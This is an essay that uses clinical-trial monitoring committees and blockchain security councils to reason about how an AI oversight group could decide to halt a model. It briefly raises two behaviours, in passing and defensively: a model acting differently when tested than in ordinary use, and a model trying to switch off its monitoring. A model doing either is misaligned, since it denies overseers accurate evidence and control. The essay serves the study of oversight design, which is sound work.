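A European breast cancer trial shows why the early limits need to be strict. Between 1979 and 1985, doctors randomly assigned patients to receive chemotherapy or not, and the trial's statistician checked the results about every six months. In May 1985, after 86 deaths among 399 patients, chemotherapy appeared to cut the death rate by 47 percent, with a p-value of 0.004. By March 1988, after 202 deaths among 410 patients, the reduction was only 16 percent and could easily have been due to chance. The survival result had been significant at the 5 percent level at four checks in a row, but it never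 reached the Haybittle-Peto limit.

In AI, repeated testing is probably more dangerous when a company wants to restart a model, because engineers can keep trying until a test comes out clean. A model that misbehaves in 1 percent of runs has a 5 percent chance of passing the Friday model's 300-run test by luck. If the engineers try five repairs that don't work and rerun the full test after each, the model has a 22 percent chance of passing at least once. Requiring about 460 clean runs in each test would bring that chance back to 5 percent. The oversight group should therefore ask how many times the engineers have run the test, including failed attempts.

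### Predicting how a trial will end

Committees also have to judge whether a disappointing trial is worth finishing. They can calculate its conditional power, which is the probability that it will end with a significant result given the data so far and an assumption about the remaining data.

The same interim results could justify finishing a trial or abandoning it, depending on what the committee assumes about the drug's effect in the rest of the trial. Suppose a trial is large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the benefit its designers hope for. Halfway through, patients on the new drug are doing better than the others by half a standard error (a measure of how much the difference typically varies by chance). The trial has a 51 percent chance of success if the drug works as well as the designers hoped in the second half, a 4 percent chance if the small difference seen so far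 continues, and a 1 percent chance if the drug does nothing.

An AI oversight group could similarly ask what the next two weeks of tests might find and whether any likely result would change its decision. For example, if the engineers need 300 clean runs and the twentieth has a fault, the model has already failed, and the other 280 runs can only help to explain why.

### Stopping for benefit and stopping for harm

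Trials that stop early because a treatment seems to work tend to exaggerate its benefit, since a committee is most likely to stop a trial when chance has made the treatment look good. In a 2005 review, Victor Montori and colleagues examined 143 such trials. Half had stopped after 66 or fewer patients had the event being counted, such as a death, and in the typical trial the treatment appeared to cut the risk of that event nearly in half.

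In 2010, Dirk Bassler and colleagues tried to measure how much stopping a trial early exaggerates a treatment's benefit. They compared 91 trials that stopped early with 424 trials of the same questions that did not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If a treatment made no difference in the full-length trials, it would typically appear to reduce risk by 29 percent in a trial that stopped early. Some statisticians objected that this comparison overstates the bias, because trials are more likely to run to the end when chance does not favor the treatment early on.

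An oversight group should expect a similar distortion in alarming test results. The group meets because a test went badly, and in some of those tests chance will have made the model look worse than it is. The Friday model misbehaved in 3 of 50 runs, or 6 percent, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent. If engineers repair the model and then measure a rate of 3 percent, the repair may have had no effect. They can check by retesting the unrepaired version alongside the repaired one, as a trial compares treated patients with a control group.

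Committees usually demand less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, according to the FDA. An exception is when the treatment also seems to be working, because the committee may need a more precise measure of the harm before it can weigh it against the benefit.

The Women's Health Initiative, a large US study funded by the NIH, planned specifically to monitor breast cancer in its trials of hormone therapy. One trial gave estrogen plus progestin, or a placebo, to 16,608 women after menopause. It was due to last about eight and a half years, but in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the breast cancer results crossed the limit for harm. There were 38 cases a year per 10,000 women on hormones, compared with 30 per 10,000 on placebo. Heart disease, strokes and blood clots had also increased, and an overall index of risks and benefits pointed toward harm. The oversight committee recommended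 stopping, and the treatment ended.

No individual doctor could have noticed an extra 8 cases a year among 10,000 women. A single team may likewise be unable to notice a rare fault in an AI model, which is a good reason for an oversight group to receive incident reports from the whole company.

A companion trial of estrogen alone was a harder case. By late 2003, women taking estrogen were having about 12 more strokes a year per 10,000 than women on placebo. No result had crossed a limit set in advance, and the committee was divided over whether to stop. The NIH had to decide how much risk healthy women should bear for a clearer answer, and it ended the treatment in February 2004, about a year early. An AI company's board has a similar role when its oversight group agrees on the evidence but not on how much risk to accept.

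### Consensus or a vote

Hinga, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials*, interviewed 22 people from nine countries who had served on such committees. Most said their committees reached recommendations mainly by consensus, and they felt that votes should be rare. They considered an effective chair crucial. Most had joined through colleagues or collaborators, and only one mentioned any training specifically for the role. Members recruited this way may get along well, but they are also more likely to share blind spots.

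Data monitoring committees for clinical trials have varying written rules for reaching a decision. Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues analyzed 13 charters in *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (2025). Five charters made consensus the preferred method but allowed a vote if members could not agree, and three relied on voting. Most of the rest did not explain how the committee would decide. Only three of the 13 required the sponsor or the trial's leaders to respond to a recommendation by a deadline.

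Only two of the charters covered a dispute between the committee and the people running the trial. One called for an outside arbitrator. The other let the committee disband but barred its members from making their recommendations public. If an AI oversight group disbanded without explanation, the board would learn only that something was wrong, so the group should at least be free to explain itself to the board.

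The sample is small and unrepresentative, partly because charters are hard to obtain. Eckstein and colleagues requested the charters of 18 Covid-19 trials and received four, and they found three others among documents disclosed in lawsuits. Twenty years earlier, *Data monitoring in randomized controlled trials* (Clemens, Elbourne and colleagues, 2005) reported that few of the 25 major trial organizations surveyed had formal policies for these committees. AI companies are therefore not unusual in keeping their voting rules private or in having none.

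Consensus suits a data monitoring committee (DMC) better than it would suit an AI oversight group in an emergency. A DMC's charter usually settles part of the argument in advance, and its members have no financial stake in the result. In an oversight group made up of employees, the person with the strongest motive to block agreement may be the one whose project is at risk. The group could instead discuss the evidence for a fixed time, such as two hours, and then vote.

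Research on juries suggests that the content of the discussion influences jurors most before the first vote, and that pressure to conform matters more once they know how many people are on each side. Members of an oversight group should therefore keep their first judgments private, including any written ones, until they have talked through the evidence.

### Security councils and pause guardians

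A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Programs running on it can hold billions of dollars, and in many projects the owners of a special token vote on changes to the software. A vote can take a week or more, but a thief who finds a flaw may need only minutes to exploit it, so many projects give a small group emergency powers.

A pause guardian has a narrow version of these powers. In the second version of Compound, a lending project, the guardian can switch off functions such as new borrowing, but users can still repay loans and withdraw their money. Only a vote of token holders can switch the functions back on. OpenAI could design Control Room similarly, so that one person can withdraw a research job's permission to use a model but several must agree to restore it.

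A guardian's powers can also be too narrow. In September 2021, an update to Compound contained a bug that gave some users far more of the project's tokens than they were due. The guardian could pause borrowing but not these payments. Any fix had to go through the project's voting process, which took about a week and left tokens worth tens of millions of dollars at risk. A group that can postpone an AI model's release but can't stop its internal use has a similar gap in its authority.

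Pauses can also work as intended. In November 2023, the guardian of Aave, another lending project, paused one of its main markets after a report of a serious flaw. Aave withheld the details so that nobody could exploit the flaw. Token holders then approved a fix, and the market reopened later that month. Because they voted on the fix, they supported the pause only indirectly.

A security council has wider powers. Token holders elect the 12 members of the security council at Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, according to BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH*. Arbitrum's constitution, as published in 2023, sets these rules.

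- An emergency action needs the approval of nine of the 12 members. They may take one only in a real security emergency, such as a critical flaw in the network.

- Afterward, the council must publish a report explaining what it did and why the action was justified.

- Nine council members can remove a colleague. Token holders can also remove a member if at least five-sixths of the votes cast favor removal and those votes represent at least 10 percent of all eligible tokens.

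- Token holders can reduce the council's emergency powers or abolish them.

Arbitrum's council needs nine of its 12 members to act in an emergency, so four absences can prevent a response. If each member has an 80 percent chance of being reachable in time, fewer than nine will be available in about one emergency in five. Arbitrum has a good reason to accept this risk, because the council can replace the network's software, and a dishonest council could steal from everyone who uses it. An AI oversight group that can only stop a model poses much less of this danger, so it can safely use a lower threshold.

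Some projects also limit how long such powers last. ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum, created a security council in 2024 whose only power was to cancel proposals before they took effect. Four of its eight members had to agree, and the power was set to expire after two years.

### The Arbitrum freeze of April 2026

Over a weekend in April 2026, hackers stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency project. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported that an address on Arbitrum linked to the theft held 30,766 units of ether, Ethereum's currency. Late on Monday, April 20, Arbitrum's security council moved the ether out of the hackers' reach.

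Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council moved the stolen ether. The council replaced part of the network's software with a version that could send a transaction as though it came from someone else's address, used it to transfer the ether, and then restored the original software, all in a single operation. Other contributors had prepared the transaction, and the council checked it before signing.

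In a public statement quoted by NewsBTC, Arbitrum gave two reasons for the decision: law enforcement had provided information about the hacker's identity, and the council was committed to the network's security and integrity. The announcement on the project's forum describes the technical steps in detail but omits the vote and the arguments for and against.

Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* reported that nine of the 12 council members voted for the freeze, exactly the number required. Griff Green, a council member, wrote that they had debated it for "countless hours." When software enforces a threshold, the transaction can go ahead as soon as the ninth member signs, so the other three may have disagreed, been asleep or not been needed. An AI company that records its oversight group's votes should distinguish among opposition, abstention and absence.

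The council left the wider body of token holders to decide whether to release the money and where to send it. This limited the council's role, but it also meant the freeze had no expiry date, so the ether would stay where it was if the token holders could not agree.

People who commented on the announcement mostly approved of the freeze and asked for clearer rules on who may request such an action, what evidence the council needs and how soon a vote must follow. One pointed out that the council had shown it could act in the name of any address, a much broader power than recovering stolen money. The law firm Travers Smith called the decision surprising and perhaps controversial in its article *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*.

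The constitution restricts the council to security emergencies, so another commenter went too far in claiming that no published criteria existed. But its example of an emergency is a flaw in the network itself, and this theft involved a bridge, a service that connects different blockchains. It is debatable whether the rule covers stolen money that merely passes through Arbitrum. OpenAI's rules leave a similar doubt about the Friday result. A group that stretches its emergency powers to cover an unforeseen case should explain its interpretation promptly, since the next group will probably treat it as a precedent.

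### Where AI evidence differs

Stopping boundaries work best when a committee knows in advance what it will count. A trial usually has one main outcome, such as death, and measures it in two comparable groups. An AI oversight group may have a test score, activity logs, an engineer's suspicion and an outside evaluator's report, with no common scale for combining them. If a company runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one.

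A company could deal with part of this problem by choosing in advance a few results that would halt a model automatically, such as any attempt to switch off monitoring during ordinary use. It would have to leave the rest to judgment, as medicine does to some extent, which the estrogen trial showed. One of the charters that Eckstein and colleagues studied let a committee recommend ending its trial whenever continuing was not "ethical," but did not define the word.

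An AI system is also more likely than a drug to change while it is being studied. A trial normally tests the same drug throughout, so each month's results add to the evidence from earlier months. Developers may retrain a model every few weeks, so 200 clean runs of an earlier version can't simply be added to 100 clean runs of the current one.

A more serious difference is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested, while a drug has the same chemical effects whether or not anyone is monitoring the patient. Stopping boundaries correct only for chance, so a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere could satisfy even the strictest boundary. Repeating the same test would make the group more confident in a wrong answer, so it also needs evidence from ordinary use, such as activity logs.

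Blockchain emergencies are usually easier to recognize than AI ones. Anyone could see on the public record that the ether had moved, and the council mainly debated whether to intervene. The Friday group does not yet know whether it has found a danger or a badly designed test. Freezing stolen money also mainly hurts the thief, while halting a model takes a useful tool away from people who have done nothing wrong. Nine people agreed to the Arbitrum freeze, but for these reasons that is weak evidence that a similar share of an AI oversight group could agree in time.
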